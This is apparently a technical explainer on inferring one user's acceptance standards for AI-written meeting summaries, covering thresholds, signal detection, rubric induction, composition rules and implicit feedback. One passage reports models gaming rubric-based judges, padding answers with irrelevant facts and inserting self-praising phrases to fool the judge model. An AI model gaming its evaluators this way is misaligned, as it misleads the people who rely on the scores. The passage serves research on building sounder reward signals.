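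Verdicts from last year may therefore reflect a lower threshold than the user has now. Chen and colleagues estimated the drift for each model from votes on pairs that didn't include it. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can similarly estimate one user's drift by slipping a few old summaries into each round of reviews. If the user now rejects summaries they used to accept, the developer can adjust the older labels or give them less weight.

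### Deciding what to let through

Even with a known threshold, a developer has to decide how sure to be before letting an output through. Let *p* be the chance that the user will find the output acceptable. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a false acceptance costs *k*. Letting the output through costs k(1 − p) on average, and flagging it costs *p*. Letting it through is cheaper when k(1 − p) < p, which gives:

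**accept when p > k / (k + 1)**

In terms of the margin, this means accepting an output when *m* > ln *k*. Our user accepts A 73% of the time, B 38%, C 18% and D 5%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and only A passes. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 90% and even A goes to review. A passes only when *k* is below about 2.7.

The user can help set *k* by saying how many good summaries they would check to avoid missing one bad one. In the film-review experiment, raising the bar avoided 147 false acceptances but caused 474 extra false alarms, or about 3.2 for each false acceptance avoided. By the same reasoning, this was worthwhile only if a false acceptance was more than 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

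A goes to review even though its score is above the threshold, because the user is inconsistent and would reject it on about a quarter of occasions. The 73% is the right figure for *p* if the developer wants to avoid rejections. A developer who instead wants to meet the user's underlying standard should set *p* to their confidence that A's true margin is above zero. After the 100 answers about A and B, that confidence would be close to 100%, so A would pass even with k = 9.

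Either way, *p* has to be accurate for the outputs the system selects. The winner of a best-of-32 selection is more likely than other outputs to have an inflated score, so a developer should check *p* against the user's verdicts on winners.

### Sensitivity and strictness

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates two reasons a judge might miss errors. The judge may be bad at telling errors from acceptable outputs (low *sensitivity*), or may need a lot of evidence before flagging anything (low *strictness*).

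Let H be the share of errors that the judge flags and FA the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

**d′ = z(H) − z(FA)**

**c = −½ [ z(H) + z(FA) ]**

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means greater sensitivity, and a lower *c* means greater strictness. A judge that flags 84% of errors and 16% of acceptable outputs has a d′ of about 2 and a *c* of 0. One that flags 98% of errors and 50% of acceptable outputs also has a d′ of about 2, but its *c* is about −1. The second judge catches more errors because it is stricter, not because it is better at telling errors from acceptable outputs.

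These formulas show that the 70% reduction in false acceptances on the film reviews came from the system becoming much stricter, with no improvement in recognising errors. Ordinary best-of-32 flagged 46% of errors and 5% of acceptable outputs, which gives a d′ of 1.6 and a *c* of 0.9. With the raised bar, it flagged 84% and 34%, which gives a d′ of 1.4 and a *c* of −0.3. The formulas assume that the evidence for errors and for acceptable outputs follows bell curves of equal width, so the small drop in d′ may not mean much.

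Users differ in both respects too. The voters in Chen and colleagues' study may have raised their standards, or they may have learned to notice more flaws. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models that review recommendations. A long, rigorous-looking explanation might make errors harder to catch, which would lower sensitivity, or it might make the reviewer more doubtful, so that it rejects more correct work.

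A developer can tell whether our user has become stricter or is noticing more mistakes by planting mistakes in some summaries and leaving others clean. If the user starts rejecting more of both kinds, they have become stricter, and the developer should move the threshold. If they reject more of the faulty ones only, they are noticing more mistakes, and the developer should recheck some of the summaries the user accepted earlier. When a reward model misses too many errors and also raises too many false alarms, moving its threshold can only reduce one problem by making the other worse. The model needs greater sensitivity, which might come from more labelled examples or from access to the meeting transcript.

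## Turning judgements into written criteria

A reward model can separate good summaries from bad ones without giving the user any way to see how. If it has learned a shortcut from the user's judgements, such as favouring length, the user can't find it among the model's billions of parameters. If the developer turns the same judgements into written criteria, the user can read them, notice "prefer longer summaries" and cross it out. These criteria are drawn from judgements the user has already made, rather than written by the user with help from a tool, so they can include rules the user never thought to mention.

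Explaining a choice in words also helps to rule out silly reasons for it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes early in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason, but a language model asked to explain the choice in words will usually suggest sensible ones.

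### Finding principles that explain choices

In Constitutional AI, a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this. They start with a person's choices and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

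1. A language model reads one comparison at a time, including which output the person chose, and proposes several principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies every remaining principle to every comparison and records whether it favours the first output, the second or neither.
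5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top few.

Suppose our user has compared 40 pairs of summaries. "Prefer the summary that records every decision" applies to 20 pairs and gets 18 right and 2 wrong, for a total of 16. "Prefer the longer summary" applies to all 40 and gets 27 right and 13 wrong, for a total of 14. Both make the list because complete summaries tend to be longer, and only the user, not the program, can tell which rule they had in mind.

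This happens with real data too. Findeis and colleagues inferred lists of principles from AlpacaEval, a public set of human choices between AI answers, and some of the lists included a preference for verbose or redundant answers. The annotators probably never meant to follow such a rule. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with people's choices, and that several lists may explain the same choices equally well.

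A list of criteria can seem to predict a person's choices well only because the judge model already shares that person's tastes. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o predicted people's choices about as well without a list as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore swapped the winner and loser in every comparison, inferred a list from 65 of the swapped choices and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the swapped choices without the list and 66% with it, so the list did contain information about the choices. Developers can check whether a list helps on the comparisons that the judge model gets wrong by itself, since they can't reverse a real user's tastes.

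The evidence about individual people is much weaker. Findeis and colleagues inferred three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users, one of whom had made 9 choices and the other 12. Each list improved predictions of its own user's choices but not of the other user's. However, they tested each list on the same choices they had used to create it. With so few choices, some principles will fit by luck. A principle that favoured outputs at random would match at least eight of nine choices 2% of the time, so 100 such candidates would include about two that looked excellent.

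### Finding features that affect choices

Asking for the reasons behind one comparison at a time can miss patterns across a whole dataset. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for the patterns first and then puts them into words. It reports that this finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as the method of Findeis and colleagues.

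The method first converts each output into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one embedding in each pair from the other to represent how the two outputs differ. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that describes data as combinations of a few recurring patterns, learns 32 of these patterns, called features, from all the differences in the dataset. About four features are active for any one pair.

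A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". To check the phrase, another model uses it to judge 300 further pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the answers don't match its actual values. Finally, they estimate how the feature affects choices:

**P(first output chosen) = σ(a + b·u + c·ℓ)**

Here *u* is how much more of the feature the first output has than the second, and ℓ is how many more words it has. The coefficient *b* therefore measures the effect of the feature when both outputs are the same length. For our user, this could separate the effect of completeness from that of length, as long as some of the complete summaries were short.

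Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Direct answers and structured layouts did well throughout, but most preferences were specific to one dataset. The table gives some of the effects from five of them, in percentage points and with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
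| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM, conversations about values and controversial topics | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment, answers written to reflect diverse values | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
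| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these preferences conflict. Jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets, and the resulting reward model may not match anyone's standard.

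Developers can act on features that are readable. Movva and colleagues examined the Chatbot Arena pairs behind the dislike of refusals and found that voters had often chosen an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% with the original labels, and its performance on other subjects stayed about the same.

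The dislike of sustainability shows why a criterion needs to specify when it applies, as well as whether a feature counts for or against an answer. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that people had marked answers down for raising sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question. A rubric that penalised every mention would wrongly mark down answers to questions about topics such as recycling, where sustainability is relevant.

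The features predict choices fairly well. They scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Two summaries that differ only in giving 12 May or 21 May would have nearly identical embeddings. A developer could use the method to learn what our user thinks of length and layout, and perhaps of omissions, but it would probably miss the rule about wrong dates.

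It can also show what a set of comparisons could reveal before anyone judges them, because the first two stages don't use people's choices. People received the same instructions for PRISM and Community Alignment, but PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differed in content. A developer could likewise check that a batch of summaries varies in completeness before asking the user to compare them.

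### Learning a rubric from comments

Reviewers usually name the fault in their comments, but a comment such as "What did we decide?" applies to one sentence of one summary, and the developer needs the general rule behind it. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) look for such rules by trying to predict what a reviewer will write.

A language model first drafts a rubric from past comments. Each criterion has a condition for when it applies, the concern to raise, a boundary that separates it from similar criteria, and examples. A model then reads a document in which the reviewer commented on a particular passage, predicts the comment using the rubric, and lists the criteria it applied. A judge model compares the prediction with the real comment and scores it from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern at the same level of detail.

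Failed predictions guide the revision. Suppose our user marked "The team discussed the budget" and wrote "What did we decide?", but the model applied a criterion about vague wording and predicted "This is too vague." The program records which criterion led to each prediction, so the model that revises the rubric can narrow the vagueness criterion and add one about discussions reported without an outcome. It can also split a criterion that is too broad or merge two that overlap. Yoshida and colleagues repeated this for ten rounds and kept the rubric that worked best on a separate set of documents.

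They tried the method on nine tasks, with these average scores on new documents:

| What the model had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The most similar past comment, copied | 1.58 |
| No rubric | 2.90 |
| Three similar past comments as examples | 3.97 |
| The first draft of the rubric | 4.66 |
| The revised rubric | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from having a rubric at all. Revising the rubrics added 0.27 of the 2.03-point gain, though it also made them more complete. For research proposals, the list grew from five criteria to nine. One new criterion addressed literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

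The average probably overstates how well the method would work for our user. Only two of the nine tasks, reviewing research proposals and reviewing essays, used comments written by people, and scores on those rose by 0.4 and 0.7 points. In the other seven, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, and the average rise was 2.4 points. A rubric is easier to recover when the comments were based on one. The same model also wrote and graded the predictions.

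The task also always identified the passage the reviewer had commented on, so the model never had to decide whether anything was wrong. A developer who wants to predict errors should include passages that the user read and left alone, and check that the rubric doesn't produce complaints about them.

### Criteria for a single request

A general criterion such as "every decision must appear" requires the judge model to identify the decisions itself. A rubric for one meeting can name them, as in "records the decision to drop the supplier". This makes omissions much easier to catch, but somebody has to write a new rubric for every meeting.

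*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics of this kind to train a language model. People wrote a separate rubric for each request, averaging about 10 criteria for everyday requests and 18 for science and mathematics questions. A judge model marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. Meeting a criterion with a negative weight reduced the reward.

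A fixed list works less well as training goes on, because the model finds ways to score highly that the list's writer didn't anticipate. Rezaei and colleagues describe a question about testing for carbon dioxide whose rubric rewarded any answer mentioning that limewater turns milky, so an answer padded with an irrelevant fact about acids got full marks. They also cite earlier work in which models learned to fool the judge model by praising their own answers with phrases like "The following advice is the most relevant", which few people would think to forbid before seeing it.

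To solve this, they keep adding criteria during training. For each request, the program generates eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. Another language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights, and merges duplicates. This typically adds about eight criteria. Models trained this way scored up to 8% higher on several tests than models trained with the fixed rubrics.

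Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training step is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. So leaving out one important criterion can do as much harm as leaving out many trivial ones. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum and that the criteria already on the list have the right weights.

No user takes part in this. A language model judges which differences matter and how much, so the new criteria reflect the model's standard for a better answer. Our developer could still use the method to find candidate criteria. If the newest summaries have started to open with "Here is a complete and accurate summary", comparing them with last month's would reveal this, and the user could say whether it matters.

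### From a list to a verdict

Even an accurate list of criteria doesn't determine which output is better when the criteria conflict. Suppose our user's list has three criteria: correct dates, action items first and short summaries. One summary has a wrong date but does much better on the other two criteria than a summary with the right date. A majority vote among the criteria picks the summary with the wrong date by two to one, but our user would pick the one with the right date.

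Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the composition rule matters. They inferred principles from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six language models, which gave 18 combinations of model and dataset. For each one, they kept the principles fixed and combined them in several ways to predict people's choices on new pairs. They then repeated the experiment with principles they had refined:

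| How the principles combine | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A judge model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge model and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. Together with their accuracies, this implies that both were right on about 49% of pairs and both wrong on 24%. On the remaining 27%, the judge model was right 15 times for every 11 that the vote was right. The judge model's advantage may come from its own preferences, which can fill gaps in a vague list, rather than from the principles. Clifford and colleagues therefore recommend testing a list only together with whatever applies it.

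Their refinement tests each candidate principle on a sample of up to 100 comparisons and quickly discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a principle is right only slightly more often than chance, a language model rewrites it to be clearer and more general, using examples of where the principle succeeded and where it failed.

Agreement between the judge model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and the vote became almost as accurate as the judge. This is useful because anyone can check a vote by counting. But the judge model improved by only one point. The clearer wording seems to have turned many disagreements into shared right answers, while the share of pairs that both methods got wrong, calculated as before, stayed at about 24%. Those pairs may depend on criteria missing from the list, or people may have chosen inconsistently.

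The refinement also did little to make different language models apply a principle in the same way. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair, they picked the same output as the one it favoured 72.2% of the time before the refinement and 73.0% after it. A single model asked twice picked the same output 80.5% of the time. Replacing the judge model may therefore change how a user's written criteria are interpreted, even if nobody edits them.

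All these rules only determine which of two outputs is better, so before using an inferred principle to flag errors, the developer still has to ask the user whether breaking it is enough to reject a summary.

### Why weighted sums can fail

Many rubrics give each criterion a weight and add up the results, but a weighted sum can't represent a user who cares most about whatever is worst. Suppose a user rates summaries from 0 to 10 for accuracy and completeness, and takes the lower rating as the overall score. A summary rated 5 for both gets 5. One rated 10 for accuracy and 2 for completeness gets 2, as does one with those ratings reversed. The user prefers the balanced summary to either of the others, but any positive weights would give at least one of the others a higher score.

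Now give accuracy a weight *w* and completeness the rest, 1 − w. The balanced summary scores 5 whatever *w* is. To rank it above the other two, we need:

**10w + 2(1 − w) < 5, so w < 3/8**

**2w + 10(1 − w) < 5, so w > 5/8**

No weight satisfies both, and more data won't help. The two lopsided summaries average 6 under any weights, so at least one of them must score higher than the balanced one.

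The weights can also mislead someone who only wants to know what the user cares about. Suppose the user accepts a summary only if it is both correct and complete, so the two matter equally. The developer has 60 verdicts: 10 on faultless summaries, 30 on correct but incomplete ones, 10 on complete but incorrect ones and 10 on summaries with both faults. The best-fitting weighted sum gives correctness a weight of 0.4 and completeness 0.6. Completeness seems more important only because the sample contains so many incomplete summaries. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that an unbalanced sample can even reverse the apparent order of importance.

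More flexible formulas solve some of these problems. Multiplying the ratings puts the balanced summary first, since 5 × 5 is more than 10 × 2. But Kitch and Shah prove that a formula still can't represent some reasonable standards, even if it can rescale each rating, multiply the ratings and rescale the result. They describe the worst-case error as comparable to that of random guessing, up to a constant factor. That factor is very small in their proof, which guarantees an average squared error of only about 0.00005 on a scale where the maximum is 1. The theorem shows that more data can't eliminate the error, but it doesn't show that the error is large.

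### Learning the composition rule

Kitch and Shah's alternative assumes only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Functions with this property are called *monotone*. Taking the lower of two ratings is monotone, and so is any weighted sum without negative weights. If *s* stands for the ratings on the separate criteria and *v* for the overall rating, their method looks for the monotone rule *f* that minimises:

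**average of (f(s) − v)² + λ · average of (f(s) − g(s))²**

The first term measures how badly the rule fits the user's overall ratings. The second measures how far the rule is from *g*, the closest weighted sum. When λ is 0, the rule can take any monotone shape, and when λ is infinite, it has to be a weighted sum. The program tries 20 values of λ, fits a rule with each to three-quarters of the data and keeps the value that best predicts the rest. For a combination of ratings that never occurred in the data, the program uses the midpoint of the range that monotonicity allows.

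If the user's rule is a weighted sum, this does nearly as well as fitting a weighted sum directly. If it isn't, the error still shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but maybe slowly. According to the bound Kitch and Shah prove, halving the error takes about four times as much data with two criteria and 64 times as much with six.

That is a serious limitation when the data come from one person. In one simulation with two criteria, the overall score was the lower of the two weighted ratings. A weighted sum had 1.2 times the error of the monotone rule after 50 ratings and over 13 times the error after 1,000, so a developer with a few dozen ratings from our user would gain little from the monotone rule. A handful of pass-or-fail criteria may be better. Three of them have only eight combinations, and the developer can ask the user about each combination.

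With plenty of data, real ratings do depart from weighted sums. Kitch and Shah studied Tripadvisor reviews in which guests rated a hotel overall and on six criteria, such as service, location and cleanliness. On 332,349 reviews from 2019, the monotone rule predicted overall ratings with a squared error of 0.217, compared with 0.245 for a weighted sum. Most of the error in both cases comes from guests who gave the same six ratings but different overall ones, which no rule based on those six ratings can predict. After subtracting an estimate of that part, the monotone rule's error was 0.013, 69% lower than the weighted sum's 0.041.

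The shape of the rule is more interesting than the gain in accuracy. With the other ratings at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference to the overall rating, while raising it from four to five made almost none. One bad feature can therefore hurt a guest's opinion of a stay more than one excellent feature can improve it. Similarly, a wrong date may ruin a summary for our user even if the rest is excellent.

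Academic reviewers combine criteria differently. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference where reviewers rate soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and give an overall rating from 0 to 10. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two ratings were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. A purely linear rule predicted new reviews worse than any other version Kitch and Shah tried.

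They also compared each reviewer's overall rating with the one implied by that reviewer's ratings of the three criteria. The median gap was 0.8 points, and in 1% of reviews it was more than 3. In a simplified model where the conference accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, replacing the actual ratings with the implied ones would change 16% of decisions. Kitch and Shah treat the gap as a bias, but acknowledge that a reviewer may have had a good reason that the form didn't ask about. When a single user shows a large gap, for example by rejecting a summary that does well on every listed criterion, the developer should ask why, because the list may be missing a criterion.

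The assumption of monotonicity can also fail. Our user might want more detail up to a point and less beyond it, in which case a rating of "amount of detail" would violate the assumption. Asking whether the amount of detail is right avoids this.

### Prediction and recognition

An inferred rubric should predict judgements that were not used to create it, and the user should recognise it as their own standard. Both tests are needed because a rubric may predict well by relying on a feature, such as length, that only correlates with the user's real criterion, and a user may recognise themselves in a flattering rubric that poorly predicts what they will accept.

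Wojtowicz and colleagues ran both tests. A language model suggested reasons for choosing between options and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. About 900 people then made 20 choices each, half between films and half between actions in a dilemma. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences and could keep or remove each one. Others could change the strength of each inference, on a scale from "skip" to "love" in the film study.

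Using the named dimensions made predictions of held-out choices 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than using ten random ones. People's corrections had a smaller and less consistent effect:

| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Changing their strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, people preferred the description of their tastes that included their corrections. This preference was clear even for films, where keeping or removing inferences didn't improve predictions. Participants may have liked the corrected description partly because it repeated what they had just told the program. Corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, which is usual with a single user.

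The other studies tested at most whether the criteria predicted judgements. Clifford and colleagues, Yoshida and colleagues, and Kitch and Shah all predicted new judgements, but none asked the people who had made the judgements whether the criteria looked right. Findeis and colleagues predicted new choices on AlpacaEval, but not for their two individual users, neither of whom saw the principles. Rezaei and colleagues tested the trained models' answers, not whether the criteria matched a user's.

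Movva and colleagues came closest to testing recognition. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and a judge model found that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features reflect reasons people give, but the annotators never saw the features. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 features as helpful, but their ratings don't show whether the annotators would accept the descriptions.

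When the tests disagree, the developer can remove the disputed criterion and predict the user's judgements again. Suppose our user rejects "prefer longer summaries". If predictions are just as good without it, the developer can leave it out. If they get worse, length was probably standing in for something the user cares about, and the developer should look at the summaries whose predictions changed. If most of those leave out a decision, the developer can propose "every decision must appear" and ask the user whether that is right.

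## Reading errors from everyday use

Every question takes up the user's time, but people also react to outputs without being asked. They complain, repeat a request, rewrite a sentence, press a thumbs-down or close the window. These reactions cost the developer nothing, but they are harder to interpret than a requested verdict. Each can have several causes, and most outputs get no reaction.

### Complaints, corrections and repeated requests

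Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, sorted such messages into five categories. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Of the 223 that were in English and inoffensive, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. The examples below apply the categories to meeting summaries:

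| Category | Cases | Example | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | 37 | "Summarise the meeting, with the decisions" | The summary isn't what the user wants now | Whether it was wrong or the request changed |
| Point out an error and correct it | 18 | "No, the launch is on 21 May" | The fault and the remedy | Whether the user is right, and would reject the summary for this alone |
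| Point out an error without correcting it | 13 | "That's not right" | The user objects to something | What the fault is |
| Ask for clarification | 24 | "Did we decide anything about the supplier?" | The user expected more | Whether the gap is an error or the user is just curious |
| Positive feedback | 9 | "Great, thanks!" | The user is pleased | Which part pleased them, and whether they checked it |

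These messages are hard to recognise automatically. The language model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages, but only 58 of them matched the researcher's 101 cases. They then ran it on the whole collection and gathered 173,859 examples. At the same rate, about 75,000 of these would match a human label. Some of the mismatches were debatable, and a current model would probably do better.

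People also disagree about what counts as feedback. WildChat is a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat's multi-turn conversations and found them in about 12.8%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted feedback in 30 of the second messages. Counting every request for more detail as a complaint would classify nearly every follow-up as one.

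Rephrasing is the most common category and the hardest to interpret. Suppose our user asked for a summary with all the decisions and received B, which omits one. If the next message is "All the decisions, please", the user is repeating a requirement that B broke, so B was an error. If it is "Now summarise it for the board", the request has changed, and the user may not have noticed the omission. "Give me five bullet points" could be a new idea or something the user wanted all along.

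Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a test for such cases. They split each follow-up into separate points and discard any that are unclear, contradict the request or start a new task. A remaining point is a required fix (such as the correct launch date) if a reply couldn't fully satisfy the original request without it. Otherwise, it is an optional refinement (such as putting the action items first). When a language model applied the test to real conversations, about 19% of the points were fixes, 43% were refinements and 38% were discarded.

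However, the test depends only on the request. If a user always rejects summaries that don't put the action items first, but never mentions this in the request, the test will classify each rejection as a refinement. Developers should therefore watch for repeated refinements. A refinement the user asks for once may apply only to that meeting, but one that comes up after five unrelated meetings is probably an error criterion.

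### Whether complaints improve a model

For each complaint, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what the user wanted and write a new answer to match. They paired each new answer with the one that had drawn the complaint, which gave them 20,281 training pairs. Training on these pairs raised a small Llama 3 model's win rate from 22.6% to 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference system. Part of the gain probably came from imitating GPT-4, a much stronger model. When the small models wrote both answers in each pair themselves, Llama 3 reached only 29.6%, Phi 3 went from 17.4% to 18.3%, and Mistral fell from 14.7% to 12.3%.

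Liu and colleagues separated the value of the complaint from the value of a stronger model. They took requests whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them in two ways, either from the request alone or with the first answer and the complaint in view. They then trained two small models on each kind of answer, using 20,000 conversations at a time:

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with complaint |
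|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the complaints helped in three of the four cases. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, they hurt in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

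In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that complaints do help, but that the usual way of scoring answers hides it. They had a large and a small model revise answers that had drawn 1,000 real complaints, both with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of revisions that dealt with the complaint from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. A judge model compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

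Human checkers agreed only weakly with the measure of what counted as fixed in real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An experiment with planted faults is more reliable, with a kappa of 0.81. When an answer lacked a crucial detail, much as summary B does, feedback raised the share of cases in which the detail was restored from 85% to 95% for the large model and from 48% to 79% for the small one. Even a vague complaint helped the small model. In a smaller test across all the planted faults, it fixed 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

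The two earlier studies contain signs of the same scoring problem. GPT-4 tended to prefer answers written without regard to the user's wishes until Shi and colleagues gave it those wishes as a checklist. In Liu and colleagues' LMSYS data, a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint in 19% of cases when given only the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint. But 48% is no better than a tie, so the scoring can't explain everything. Another likely reason is that a complaint about one answer often doesn't apply to the other people's questions in benchmarks. For our user, it matters more whether the next summary needs fewer corrections.

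Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tested something closer to this. Their method doesn't sort messages into categories. It compares how likely the model was to write each word of its answer with how likely it would have been if it had seen the user's next message in advance:

**score of a word = ln [ P(word | request, next message, earlier words) / P(word | request, earlier words) ]**

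Training makes words with negative scores less likely. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 60% in "the launch is on 12 May", but only 5% after seeing the user's reply, "No, it's 21 May". The score is ln(0.05/0.6), about −2.5. If the user's next message is an unrelated arithmetic problem instead, the scores stay close to zero, so a change of subject has little effect on training.

The gains from real conversations were modest. The AlpacaEval 2 score of one model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% with conversations Shi and colleagues selected, and to 50.7% with unselected ones. A simulated user who liked short, casual summaries produced a much larger effect. After 50 interactions, a smaller model's summaries beat those of its original version over 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's taste, the model's summaries changed to match. But another language model played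 the user and also judged the results, and it replied every time, which real users don't.

### What an edit reveals

An edit shows the version the user wanted, so it contains more detail than most complaints. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that compares its draft with the user's edited version, infers a preference that would explain the difference, and applies that preference to later drafts.

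Edits are hard to interpret because several preferences can explain the same one. Suppose a draft summary includes the sentence "After a long discussion, the team agreed to drop the supplier, although Maria objected," and the user shortens it to "The team agreed to drop the supplier." The user may want shorter summaries, or only outcomes, or no record of who objected. Or perhaps Maria didn't object, and the user was correcting a mistake.

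Later drafts can help to show whether a user wants brevity or wants objections left out. Suppose the next draft says "Budget approved. Maria objected". This is already short, so a user who wants brevity might delete the second sentence only 30% of the time, while one who wants objections left out might delete it 90% of the time. If the two explanations were equally likely before, a deletion raises the probability that the user wants objections left out to 75%. The developer could also ask the user which explanation is right.

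An edit doesn't show that the draft was an error, either. Our user would probably trim summary A, which is long but acceptable. If the user edits to improve the text, all we can infer is that the improvement seemed worth the effort:

**r(x, edited version) − r(x, draft) > cost of editing**

Some faults take more effort to fix than others. Cutting a wordy sentence takes a few seconds, but restoring the decision missing from B may mean searching the transcript. A busy user may therefore fix wordiness often and omissions rarely, and a developer who only counts edits will wrongly conclude that wordiness matters more. Some edits also add things the system couldn't have known, such as a decision the team made after the meeting.

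### Training on reaction buttons

Reactions are easy to count. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week.

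The reward model was trained on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label of 1 if the reply had a heart and 0 if it didn't. The share of hearts in the data was raised to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. However, the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

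This labelling treats every reply without a heart as a negative example. That may be good enough for finding replies that people love, but it would be useless for finding errors, because most replies without a heart were probably acceptable. The predicted probabilities don't give a threshold for errors either, because raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% adds about 4.7 to the predicted log-odds of every reply.

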